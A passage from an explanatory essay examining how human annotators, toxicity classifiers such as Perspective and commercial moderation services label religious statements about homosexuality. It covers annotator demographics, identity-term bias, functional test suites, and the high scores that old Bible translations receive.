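Religion had a larger effect on toxicity ratings than any other trait in the model, with an odds ratio of 1.840. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a person to whom religion is not important flags 20% of comments, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.840 gives 0.46, which corresponds to flagging about 32%, so the ratio does not mean that religious people flagged 84% more comments. The LGBTQ+ ratio of 1.644 would raise the same 20% to about 29%.

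Religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters, who are sometimes the same people, both flagged more ordinary abuse than the people the researchers compared them with.

These results don't show how religious people would label S1. The researchers didn't select comments about gay people or report results for them separately, so the ratio of 1.840 is an average over insults, swearing, threats and political quarrels. Religious raters could flag S1 more often than other people, less often or equally often without visibly changing that average, because such statements were presumably a tiny part of the collection. The LGBTQ+ ratio has the same limit, though it is easier to guess whether LGBTQ+ raters would flag S1 more or less often than others.

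Conservatives and liberals were equally likely to see toxicity in random comments, but in the Cato survey they were 43 percentage points apart on "homosexuality is a sin". An average over many comments can hide a large disagreement about a particular statement.

The religion question was also broad. A Quaker, a Southern Baptist and a Muslim could all answer "very important" but disagree about whether S1 is true and whether anyone should say it in public.

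Among comments that all the raters considered toxic, only 0.4% got the same set of reasons from every rater. The survey's example of an identity attack was "Women are stupid and belong in the kitchen", which combines an insult with a claim about women's role. A participant who later saw a comment such as S5 would have had to guess whether a claim about roles was enough by itself to count as an identity attack.

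*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly because its data include the group each post was about. It analyses 135,556 labels that 8,472 annotators gave to social-media posts. Of the annotators who stated their religion, about 42% were Christian, about 20% were atheist, and about 27% answered "nothing". Only 56 were Muslim and 128 were Jewish.

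For each trait, such as being an atheist, the researchers took posts about a particular group and compared how annotators with the trait and all other annotators labeled them. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ. Intensity shows which side sees more hate when they differ, from -1 (always the others) to +1 (always the people with the trait).

If the comparison produces 100 pairs of labels and 30 differ, prevalence is 0.30. If the annotators with the trait gave the more hateful label in 24 of those 30 pairs and the less hateful one in 6, intensity is (24 - 6) / 30, or 0.6.

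Religious annotators generally saw more hate than others and atheists saw less, which is consistent with the results of Kumar and colleagues. Annotators who identified as gay also saw more, but those who identified as lesbian saw less. Contrary to a common stereotype, men saw more hate in posts about gay people than other annotators did. Their intensity was 0.74, which means they gave the more hateful label in about 87% of the cases where the two groups differed.

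Giorgi and colleagues call these differences over- and underestimates, but they stress that they have no correct answers to compare the labels with. They tested 1,950 combinations of annotator and target and corrected for the number of tests, but they used a fairly lenient significance threshold. The posts about gay people included slurs and insults as well as any statements of doctrine, so a Christian annotator could have been strict about slurs and relaxed about S1 without the figures showing it.

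### When the same belief works in opposite directions

An older study shows that this kind of reversal happens. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, some anti-Black, some vulgar but harmless, and some in African American English. They also gave the participants questionnaires about their beliefs, including one on traditionalism, which they describe as the belief that people should follow established norms, respect their elders and be obedient.

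Participants who were more traditionalist rated the vulgar posts as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25, and the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of -0.21. Conservatives showed the same pattern. Both correlations are modest, but because they have opposite signs, reporting only an average over all 15 posts would have partly cancelled them out and made traditionalism seem to matter very little.

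Something similar could explain why religious people were stricter in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Participants noticed profanity in about half of the toxic comments, and religious participants were especially likely to label toxic comments as profane or threatening. Someone who dislikes swearing for religious reasons will flag many comments on 4chan but may not object to S1, which contains no swearing and which they may have heard in church.

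This explanation fits a distinction that psychologists who study moral foundations make between concern about care, meaning protecting people from harm, and concern about purity, meaning avoiding what is degrading or unholy. A rater concerned mostly with purity might flag an obscene joke and accept S1, while a rater concerned mostly with care might do the reverse. This is only a hypothesis, because Sap and colleagues measured empathy and traditionalism, which are related to care and purity but aren't the same, and nobody in their study rated religious doctrine.

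Ratings varied with annotators' beliefs about speech as well as their beliefs about race. People who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (-0.39), and people who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more offensive (0.45). If the same is true of statements about gay people, an annotator could support same-sex marriage and still not flag S1 because he dislikes censorship. Sap and colleagues left homophobia to future work, so their figures should not be applied directly to S1.

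### How a split vote becomes a label

Suppose people who often find religious condemnation hateful have an 80% chance of flagging S1, and everyone else has a 30% chance. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is not much larger than the one in the Cato survey.

If a dataset maker hires four annotators from a group that flags S1 at a rate of 0.8 and six from a group that flags it at a rate of 0.3, the expected share of flags is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3) / 10, or 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.5, S1 is labeled toxic. Replacing one of the four with someone from the other group lowers the expected share to (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3) / 10, or 0.45, and S1 is labeled not toxic.

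A real panel won't produce exactly the expected share, because each annotator either flags the statement or doesn't. The panel with four stricter annotators has a 64% chance of reaching five flags, and the panel with three has a 49% chance. Changing one person therefore makes a noticeable difference, but random variation has a larger effect, and two panels with the same mix of people could easily give S1 different labels.

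Hiring more annotators makes the label depend less on chance and more on the mix of annotators. With a thousand annotators, 30% of them from the stricter group, S1 would almost certainly be labelled not toxic. If half came from the stricter group, the expected share of toxic votes would be 0.55, and S1 would almost certainly be labelled toxic. The dataset maker's choice of annotators would therefore decide the label.

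The mix of annotators would hardly affect the label on a crude threat. If one group flags it with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.85, the expected share of annotators who flag it is far above 0.5 on any panel. A dataset can therefore have reliable labels for most of its contents and nearly arbitrary ones for religious statements, and a single agreement score for the whole dataset won't reveal this.

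### Alternatives to one merged label

Sap and colleagues argue that a majority vote is inadequate and suggest that researchers model how ratings vary between people. Publishing every annotator's label is the simplest way to allow this.

The share of annotators who flagged S1 doesn't show why they disagreed. The share could be 0.45 because everybody was undecided, or because one group mostly flagged S1 and the other mostly didn't. In the first case, a clearer guideline might help. In the second, annotators probably understand the sentence well enough and disagree about its morality, so a clearer guideline would settle the label without changing anyone's mind.

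To distinguish the two cases, a dataset maker has to record who the annotators are. Sap and colleagues recommend collecting annotators' attitudes and backgrounds and reporting them with the data. But religion and sexual orientation are sensitive information, and annotators may reasonably refuse to disclose them. Small panels are also a problem. If four annotators each have an 80% chance of flagging S1, there is an 18% chance that no more than two will flag it, which would make their group look undecided.

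Another approach is to give each group its own classifier or its own threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Perspective, counting a label as correct if it matched whether the participant wanted to see the comment. A single threshold for everyone gave an accuracy of 0.37. Setting separate thresholds by how important religion was to participants raised this to at most 0.41, while setting them by politics or LGBTQ+ identity didn't improve it. Setting a separate threshold for each person raised the average accuracy to 0.68.

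Group thresholds probably helped so little because people in the same group disagree so much. The improvement from personal thresholds is less impressive than it looks. The researchers fitted each threshold to a person's own ratings of about 20 comments and describe no test on new comments. For about a fifth of participants, the best threshold was zero, which flags every comment.

A threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks texts. If a classifier scored "God made me gay and loves me" (S8) higher than S1, a gay reader who wanted to hide S1 would have to hide S8 too. To hide only S1, he would need a classifier trained on labels from people who share his views, as Pofcher and colleagues did for each political group. A model trained on labels from "religious" annotators would still combine the labels of Christians who teach S1 with those of Christians who reject it.

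Giorgi and colleagues tested whether several small open language models could stand in for human annotators, which would be much cheaper. They gave the model each real annotator's age, religion, politics and other traits, then had it label the same post. Solar, the model they examined most closely, showed a significant difference in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator and target, compared with 900 for the human annotators. Where both showed a significant difference, the strength and direction of Solar's differences had almost no relation to those of the human annotators.

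When given a Christian persona, Solar rated posts about bisexual people as much less hateful than it did with other personas, with an intensity of -0.84. But real religious annotators generally saw more hate than other people. The model may have applied a stereotype of what a Christian would say. A larger model might do better, but asking Christians is a more reliable way for a dataset maker to learn how they read S1.

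### Should a rule depend on who applies it?

Many people would object to all of these alternatives because a rule shouldn't vary with the rater. If S1 breaks a platform's rules when a gay moderator reads it but not when a Baptist moderator does, someone who wants to post it can't know whether it's allowed.

Majority opinion is also a poor guide to what a minority should have to tolerate. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, even a representative panel of annotators might accept a post that endorses the death penalty in Leviticus 20:13 (S6). A fixed rule against endorsing violence would protect gay people there whatever the majority believed.

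A majority vote among annotators can look neutral even though the result depends on who happened to accept the job. A prescriptive guideline also depends on whoever wrote it, but it at least shows what that person chose.

Some people would go further and give more weight to the people a statement is about. This has some appeal because gay people have more experience of how condemnation leads to worse treatment. Giorgi and colleagues accept that members of a targeted group who see more hate may have noticed something others missed. But a rule on S1 also affects believers, who may no longer be able to state their teaching in public. Their interest in stating it seems weaker when somebody posts S1 under a stranger's wedding photographs than when a church posts it on its own page.

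A platform that uses the label to remove posts for everybody needs one public rule, but a tool that uses it to filter only one person's feed doesn't. With such a tool, a gay man could hide S1 while his Catholic neighbour still saw it, and neither would decide what the other could read.

People may not distinguish between personal filtering and removal when they label comments. Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see each comment and whether it should be allowed online. When participants didn't want to see a comment, they also thought it should not be allowed online about 70% of the time. If a platform collected labels for personal filters and later used them to decide which comments to remove, many of its raters would support the removals, but the platform would be imposing their preferences on everyone else.

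## How identity terms drive false positives and misses

A classifier can give "God made me gay and loves me" (S8) a high toxicity score even if annotators labelled every training comment sensibly. The word "gay" appears more often in abusive comments than in harmless ones, so a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A classifier that relies on such words can also miss abuse that doesn't contain them.

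### How "gay" becomes a sign of toxicity

The best-known example is an early Jigsaw classifier. Dixon, Li and colleagues trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall.

In a separate test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same toxic share, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those (58%) were toxic.

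Training gradually adjusts how much each part of a text counts toward the toxicity score. When a toxic comment uses "gay" as an insult, training raises the weights of "gay" and the words around it. A harmless comment about gay history lowers the weight of "gay" again, but the talk pages contained too few such comments to cancel the effect. The trained classifier therefore gives a higher score to any sentence containing the word.

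The classifier was a neural network, which can in principle learn that "gay" is harmless in one context and abusive in another. But Dixon and colleagues explain that it needs enough examples of both. Without them, ignoring the context barely increases its error on the training data.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. The log-odds of toxicity are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a random comment, they are ln(0.096 / 0.904), or -2.24. Each word then adds a weight:

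weight = ln(share of toxic comments with the word / share of non-toxic comments with the word)

For "gay", the first share is 3% and the second works out to about 0.23%, so the weight is 2.55. Adding this to -2.24 gives 0.31, which converts to a probability of 0.58. At a threshold of 0.5, the word alone is enough to flag a comment.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from Dixon and colleagues. The last two show the results of the same calculation for each word, using the 9.6% rate.

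| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the word is toxic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | +2.55 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | +2.16 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | +1.77 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | +1.09 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | +0.81 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | +0.81 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% | +0.25 |
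| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | -0.12 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | -0.44 |

The results for the rarer words are rough, because 0.02% of the training data is only about 26 comments. A real classifier also doesn't simply add separate weights. If it did, "I am a gay Muslim", which only says who the speaker is, would score -2.24 + 2.55 + 0.81 = 1.12, a probability of 0.75.

If 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, a classifier that flags every comment with the word wrongly flags about two in five of them. Flagging on the word alone would be sensible if the rest of the comment were hidden, but the classifier has access to all of it. The people wrongly flagged are mostly talking about gay people, often about themselves. The error rate would be even higher on a forum for gay Christians, where very few comments containing "gay" are likely to be abusive.

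### Three measures of identity-term bias

Overall accuracy can hide this problem because few comments mention any particular group. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures that compare comments about a group with all other comments, which they call the background.

Their measures use AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and random scores would give 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is useful because sites choose different ones.

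In the formulas below, G⁺ and G⁻ are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the group, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the toxic and non-toxic comments in the background.

| Measure | Formula | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(G⁻ + G⁺) | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | AUC(B⁺ + G⁻) | Harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments about other things, so false positives are likely |
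| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | AUC(B⁻ + G⁺) | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments about other things, so misses are likely |

Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.85 and 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

Both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmless comment about gay people, at 0.7, scores higher than the toxic background comment, at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs in the BPSN comparison are in the right order, which makes the BPSN AUC 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

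Suppose that the comment at 0.7 is "Being gay is a sin" (S2), and that a slightly different panel of annotators would have labelled it toxic. The only harmless comment left in the group would then be the one at 0.5, which scores below both toxic background comments, so the BPSN AUC would rise to 1. The measured bias would disappear even though the classifier's scores had not changed. For a contested religious statement, these measures mostly show whether the classifier and the annotators agree.

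Borkan and colleagues also propose the negative average equality gap, which compares harmless comments about a group with harmless background comments. It is 0.5 minus the probability that a background comment scores higher than one about the group. Zero is ideal, and 0.5 means that the comments about the group always score higher. The gap can detect a bias too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones.

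### What balancing the data achieved

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic comments into line with the overall rate. By the arithmetic above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200.

They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. That sensitivity matters for religious statements on social media, because S1, S2 and S8 are all seven words or fewer.

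Balancing reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity terms by 29%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adding the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not just from having more data.

Borkan and colleagues then compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later version that used this technique. Their first test used 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am" or "I hate all".

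| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Negative equality gap, first version | Negative equality gap, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than an abusive sentence about another group more than half the time. The later version was far better at scoring harmless sentences below abusive ones. But the equality gap for "gay" hardly changed. It was 0.47, meaning that a harmless sentence containing "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence about another group about 97% of the time. Someone who flags texts at a high threshold might never notice this bias, which would show up at a low threshold or in average scores.

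Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in the artificial sentences. For short comments about gay people, the scores from the classifier's first version for toxic and non-toxic comments overlapped almost completely. The later version did better on short comments, but the improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths.

Balancing also can't teach a classifier how to treat doctrine. An encyclopedia passage shows that people can mention homosexuality harmlessly, but it doesn't show whether "Homosexual acts are sinful" (S1) is harmless. If balancing lowers the weight of "gay", the scores of S2 and S8 both fall. A believer could call this a corrected false positive, while a gay reader could call it a new miss.

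### Civil Comments and Perspective

Other developers have trained classifiers on the Civil Comments data, which Borkan and colleagues released with their measures. This dataset has a similar but smaller imbalance. Annotators labeled 450,000 comments with the groups each one referred to, so the figures cover references such as "same-sex marriage" as well as single words.

| Comments that refer to | Number | Toxic |
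|---|---|---|
| All comments, with or without an identity | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Male people | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Female people | 53,429 | 13.7% |

A reference to homosexuality raises the log-odds of toxicity by about 1.5 in this data, compared with 2.55 for the word "gay" on Wikipedia. On its own, such a reference would give a comment a 0.28 probability of toxicity, well below the usual thresholds. Comments that mention heterosexual people have nearly as high a toxicity rate, perhaps because commenters seldom mention that someone is straight unless they are arguing about sexuality.

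Jigsaw used this data for a public competition that scored entrants partly on reducing identity bias. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) explains that the competition averaged each measure across nine identity groups, so that a low value pointed to bias against at least one group. This gave developers a reason to stop their classifiers from flagging harmless mentions of these groups, but no particular reason to handle statements of doctrine well, since a few contested comments would hardly affect the average.

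Perspective was the most widely used classifier of this kind. It launched in 2017, was free, eventually covered 18 languages, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. They argue that researchers could measure its biases but not trace their causes, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were or where all its data came from.

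Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February, and it won't help existing users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study them after the shutdown.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Commercial services still had the problem seven years after Dixon and colleagues described it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They sent about five million queries using four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts.

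The table shows results for two of the datasets. ToxiGen consists of machine-written sentences whose hostility is mostly implicit, while the Civil Comments texts are longer and more openly abusive.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
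| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% (but see below) | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The miss rate reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably an error in the paper. The service's reported accuracy of 70.3% on a balanced dataset would require a miss rate of about 54%, roughly the same as Amazon's.

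Perspective flagged very few harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones, partly because of the threshold for flagging. Its AUC on the same sentences was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but most hateful sentences still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more harmless sentences. Religious statements seldom contain insults, so their labels are likely to be just as sensitive to the threshold.

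Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity terms by changing only the group named in a sentence, for example from a dominant group to a minority, and comparing the scores. They used only neutral terms, because a slur would change the sentence's meaning. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores for non-hateful text on every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 would move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5.

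The difference between "gay" and "LGBTQ+" fits the training-data explanation, since people use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "LGBTQ+" that way. The imbalance persists in newer datasets. Hartmann and colleagues selected sentences containing neutral terms for minorities from one of them, HateXplain, and 85% of those sentences were labeled as hate speech.

The researchers then used SHAP to find the words responsible for errors. SHAP hides different words in a text and measures how the score changes. For four of the five services, "gay" was among the five most influential words in false positives on at least one dataset. For Amazon, the remaining service, "homosexuality" was.

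Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and classified their causes. The ranges below cover the five services.

| Type of error | Share of the sampled errors |
|---|---|
| False positive: descriptive statement | 9% to 35% |
| False positive: neutral statement, flagged for its identity term | 6% to 27% |
| False positive: counter-speech | 6% to 9% |
| "False positive" that the researchers considered hateful | 2% to 13% |
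| Miss: implicit hate | 19% to 28% |
| Miss: unusual or indirect name for the group | 8% to 15% |
| "Miss" that the researchers considered not hateful | 7% to 12% |

A sentence such as "The Catholic Church teaches that homosexual acts are sinful" describes a doctrine and could easily appear in a news report or an encyclopedia. A service that flags it may be responding to little more than the word "homosexual", so the flag doesn't necessarily reflect a position on the doctrine.

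The two researchers' disagreements with dataset labels matter just as much for statements of doctrine. Although they used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, they still rejected a noticeable share of the labels. They also marked many errors as "unsure", often because they needed more context. They would probably have done the same with a verse from Leviticus quoted without context.

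Google's high false positive rate may be deliberate. A service that sends flagged texts to a human moderator can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes them, because the moderator can restore a harmless comment. Hartmann and colleagues reply that moderators tend to trust the software too much, and that Google's documentation gives customers little help in choosing a threshold. The results may also be out of date, since any of the five companies may have changed its model since August 2024.

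### Slurs and live chat on Twitch

Moderation software has even less time and context in live chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming platform Twitch. They sent over 107,000 messages from four research datasets to private streams so that ordinary viewers wouldn't see them.

Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages overall. On some datasets it missed up to 94%. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

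None of the eight specimen statements contains a slur. If AutoMod responds mainly to slurs, a viewer could repeatedly post "Being gay is a sin" or Leviticus 20:13 (S6) at a gay streamer without triggering it. But it might block the streamer's own message if he told other viewers which slurs people usually send him.

### HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck

Researchers can look for these weaknesses with a functional test, a set of simple sentences that each check one ability. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers 29 abilities and seven groups: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

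Most of the test set's sentences come from templates with a blank for the group's name. A classifier should flag "I hate [group]" and pass "I love [group]". If it flags both when the blank is filled with "gay people", it is relying on the identity term, and if it passes both, it is missing open hatred.

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, list the HateCheck abilities with examples. These are the most relevant to religious statements:

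| Ability | HateCheck example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement about a group | "We are a group of [group]." | Not hateful |
| Positive statement about a group | "I love [group]." | Not hateful |
| Criticism that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful |
| Denial of a hateful statement | "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful |
| Hate expressed as an opinion | "I think that [group] should all be killed." | Hateful |
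| Threat expressed as a norm | "We should get rid of [group] once and for all." | Hateful |
| Implicit derogation | "[group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful |

These sentences are useful because hardly anybody would dispute their labels, but they are much cruder than most religious condemnation. "I think that gay people should all be killed" tests whether a classifier misses a call for murder when it follows "I think". It doesn't test whether the classifier can handle "I believe that homosexual acts are sinful".

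Jin and colleagues tried to make the tests more realistic by having OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 write new sentences for 24 of the abilities, leaving out those about unusual spelling. A second model removed sentences that didn't fit, leaving 4,731. They then tested HateBERT, a classifier that performed well at the time, on both the original and new sentences. It did worse on the new sentences for 13 abilities and on the original ones for 8. Most of the new difficulties involved hateful sentences with no slurs or swearing.

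GPT-HateCheck labels the sentence "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?" hateful, but HateBERT missed it. The sentence resembles the catechism's teaching that homosexual acts are contrary to the natural law (S4). A Catholic could point out that the test sentence condemns relationships and mocks the people in them, while the catechism condemns acts and asks for respect. But a classifier trained to flag the test sentence would quite possibly learn to flag the catechism's wording too.

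The tests about transgender people raise a similar problem for "God created only male and female" (S7). One sentence labelled hateful says that trans people are "nothing more than confused individuals who need to accept their biological reality". S7 shares only the underlying claim about biology, without the insult or the demand, and these tests can't show whether a classifier separates the claim from the insult.

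Neither suite includes religious condemnation among the abilities it tests. Individual sentences may mention God or sin, but there is no systematic test of how a classifier handles scripture, doctrine or a statement that begins "My church teaches". The omission makes sense because a functional test needs a correct label, and people disagree about which label is correct for S1.

Tests could avoid that problem by comparing two scores instead of checking a label. "God made me gay and loves me" should score about the same as "God made me straight and loves me". Leviticus 20:13 followed by "and we should bring this back" should score higher than the verse alone. People on both sides of the argument about S1 could accept both tests.

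Swapping terms in S1 itself is less helpful. If "Homosexual acts are sinful" scores much higher than "Adulterous acts are sinful", a believer might call the difference bias, since both sentences condemn an act. A critic could answer that the scores should differ because sexual orientation is a protected trait and adultery isn't. The comparison would measure the word "homosexual"'s effect on the score, but it couldn't show how large that effect should be.

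### Religious identity terms

Religious words can raise scores in the same way. "Muslim" was twice as common in toxic Wikipedia comments as in comments overall. In the simplified model above, a comment containing "homosexual" has a 38% chance of being toxic. Adding "Muslim" raises the chance to 58%, enough to flag a neutral sentence such as "Muslim scholars disagree about homosexual acts".

The term "Christian" seems to bias classifiers less than some other identity terms do. Borkan and colleagues found that, in real comments, Christians were among the groups with the least bias towards toxicity and Jews were among those with the most. They attribute the pattern to how often people attack each group online.

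Some bias remained in the 2024 tests. The word "christians" was one of the five that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen and to Google's on HateXplain. Across the five services, the top-five lists also included "muslim", "jews", "mormon" and "hindu", as well as general religious words such as "holy" and "rites". Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful.

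As a result, a statement that explains where a view comes from may get a higher score than one that only asserts it. "As a Muslim, I believe homosexual acts are sinful" contains two words that can raise the score, while S1 contains one. Many human readers would consider the longer version more courteous because the speaker presents the claim as a belief.

The same problem affects gay believers, who often need to name both identities to describe their lives. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test combinations of identities, so it's unclear whether the two effects simply add up in commercial services.

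### Predictions for the specimen statements

The table lists predictions of how an older classifier that was trained on comments and relies heavily on identity terms would treat the eight specimens. The predictions are inferred from the studies above and do not cover language models that apply a written policy.

| | What is likely to affect the score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S1 "Homosexual acts are sinful" | "Homosexual" raises it, and "sinful" probably does too | Fairly high |
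| S2 "Being gay is a sin" | "Gay" raises it more than "homosexual" does | High |
| S3 Leviticus 18:22 | No term for gay people | Likely to pass, unless the archaic or sexual wording raises the score |
| S4 Catechism 2357 to 2359 | "Homosexual" raises it, while "respect" and "compassion" may lower it | Depends on which part the classifier processes |
| S5 "Wives, submit to your husbands" | No insult and no strongly affected term | Low |
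| S6 Leviticus 20:13 | No term for gay people, but a reference to death | Uncertain |
| S7 "God created only male and female" | "Male" and "female" have little effect or lower it slightly | Low |
| S8 "God made me gay and loves me" | "Gay" raises it, and "loves" may lower it | Higher than it should be, and possibly flagged |

The prediction for S8 is the most worrying because almost everyone would agree on the correct label. The word "loves" may lower its score, since Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "brave", "health" and "respect" lowered scores enough that some services missed hateful texts. S8 could therefore fall below the threshold and still score higher than "God made me tall and loves me".

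The low predictions for S5 and S7 don't mean that a classifier would assess them correctly. Under some of the sexism guidelines, annotators would label S5 sexist, so a low score would be a miss. If S7 passes, it will probably be because "male" and "female" are common in ordinary comments, not because the classifier has recognised a statement of belief.

Quoted Bible verses could produce the most unfair result. Suppose someone replies to a gay man's photograph with Leviticus 18:22, and the man answers, "It's cruel to tell gay teenagers that being gay is a sin." A classifier could easily hide his reply and leave the verse in place, because the verse doesn't name gay people and his reply uses the word "gay" twice, along with "cruel" and "sin".

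The harm from this depends on how the site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that uses scores to decide which comments its moderators read first. Comments containing "gay" would go to the front of the queue, so the man's reply might appear sooner. A site that automatically deletes high-scoring comments wouldn't show it at all.

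## Measured scores for scripture, sermons and catechisms

Leviticus 18:22 (S3) doesn't name gay people, so a classifier that relies on identity terms shouldn't flag it. But the clearest published score for a Bible passage suggests that old-fashioned wording might get a verse flagged regardless of what it teaches.

### A food law that scored 0.99

In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett, Jones and colleagues wanted to filter harmful material out of Common Corpus, a very large collection of out-of-copyright texts for training language models. Most of the texts are books and periodicals from the 18th and 19th centuries. The researchers ran a sample through s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier, an existing classifier trained on modern web text, and examined some of the highest-scoring passages.

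One of these was Deuteronomy 14:21-23, in an old translation. It forbids the Israelites to eat animals that died naturally, though they may give the meat to a resident stranger or sell it to a foreigner. It also forbids cooking a young goat in its mother's milk and tells them to eat their tithe, a tenth of the harvest, before God. The classifier gave this passage 0.99, the same score it gave a newspaper report about a drunken man who cut his mother's throat.

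Arnett and colleagues report that Bible passages scored high even when they contained no violence or other offensive material. They suggest archaic language as a possible cause, because the classifier's training data included little of it. This would be a case of domain shift, the loss of accuracy when a classifier processes text unlike its training data.

The evidence is thin because Arnett and colleagues print only one Bible passage and don't say how many they scored or how many of those scored high. Without those numbers, we can't calculate an error rate, and the passage's score of 0.99 could be typical of old Bible translations or very unusual.

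The passage also has nothing to do with sexuality. If Leviticus 18:22 scored 0.99 in the same translation, that alone wouldn't show that its teaching on homosexuality caused the score, since a rule about goats and tithes got the same score.

The score may have causes other than archaic wording. The passage ends by telling the Israelites to "fear the Lord", and Arnett and colleagues name "fear" elsewhere as a word that seems to trigger the classifier. "Dieth" and "alien" may also have raised the score. The printed text also omits the command to tithe that normally makes up verse 22 and gives that number to the sentence about the goat, perhaps because of a scanning or correction error.

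Scanning errors, capital letters and foreign languages also seemed to raise scores. A French passage full of capitals and garbled characters scored 0.97, although most of it was a church bell inscription thanking God for a successful lawsuit. Some English Bibles print "LORD" in capitals thousands of times, which might raise their scores slightly.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows that Detoxify gives very different toxic texts almost the same score near its maximum. Three of the paper's examples scored within 0.003 of each other, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that a text is nearly as toxic as a text can be. The classifier that scored Deuteronomy may behave similarly, since it scored a food law about the same as a description of a throat-cutting.

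### The replacement classifier

Arnett and colleagues responded by building their own classifier, Celadon, for historical texts. It gives a separate score from 0 to 3 for each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality (including homophobia and transphobia), religion, disability, and violence.

| Score | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any mention of stereotypes or violence is objective and doesn't promote them |
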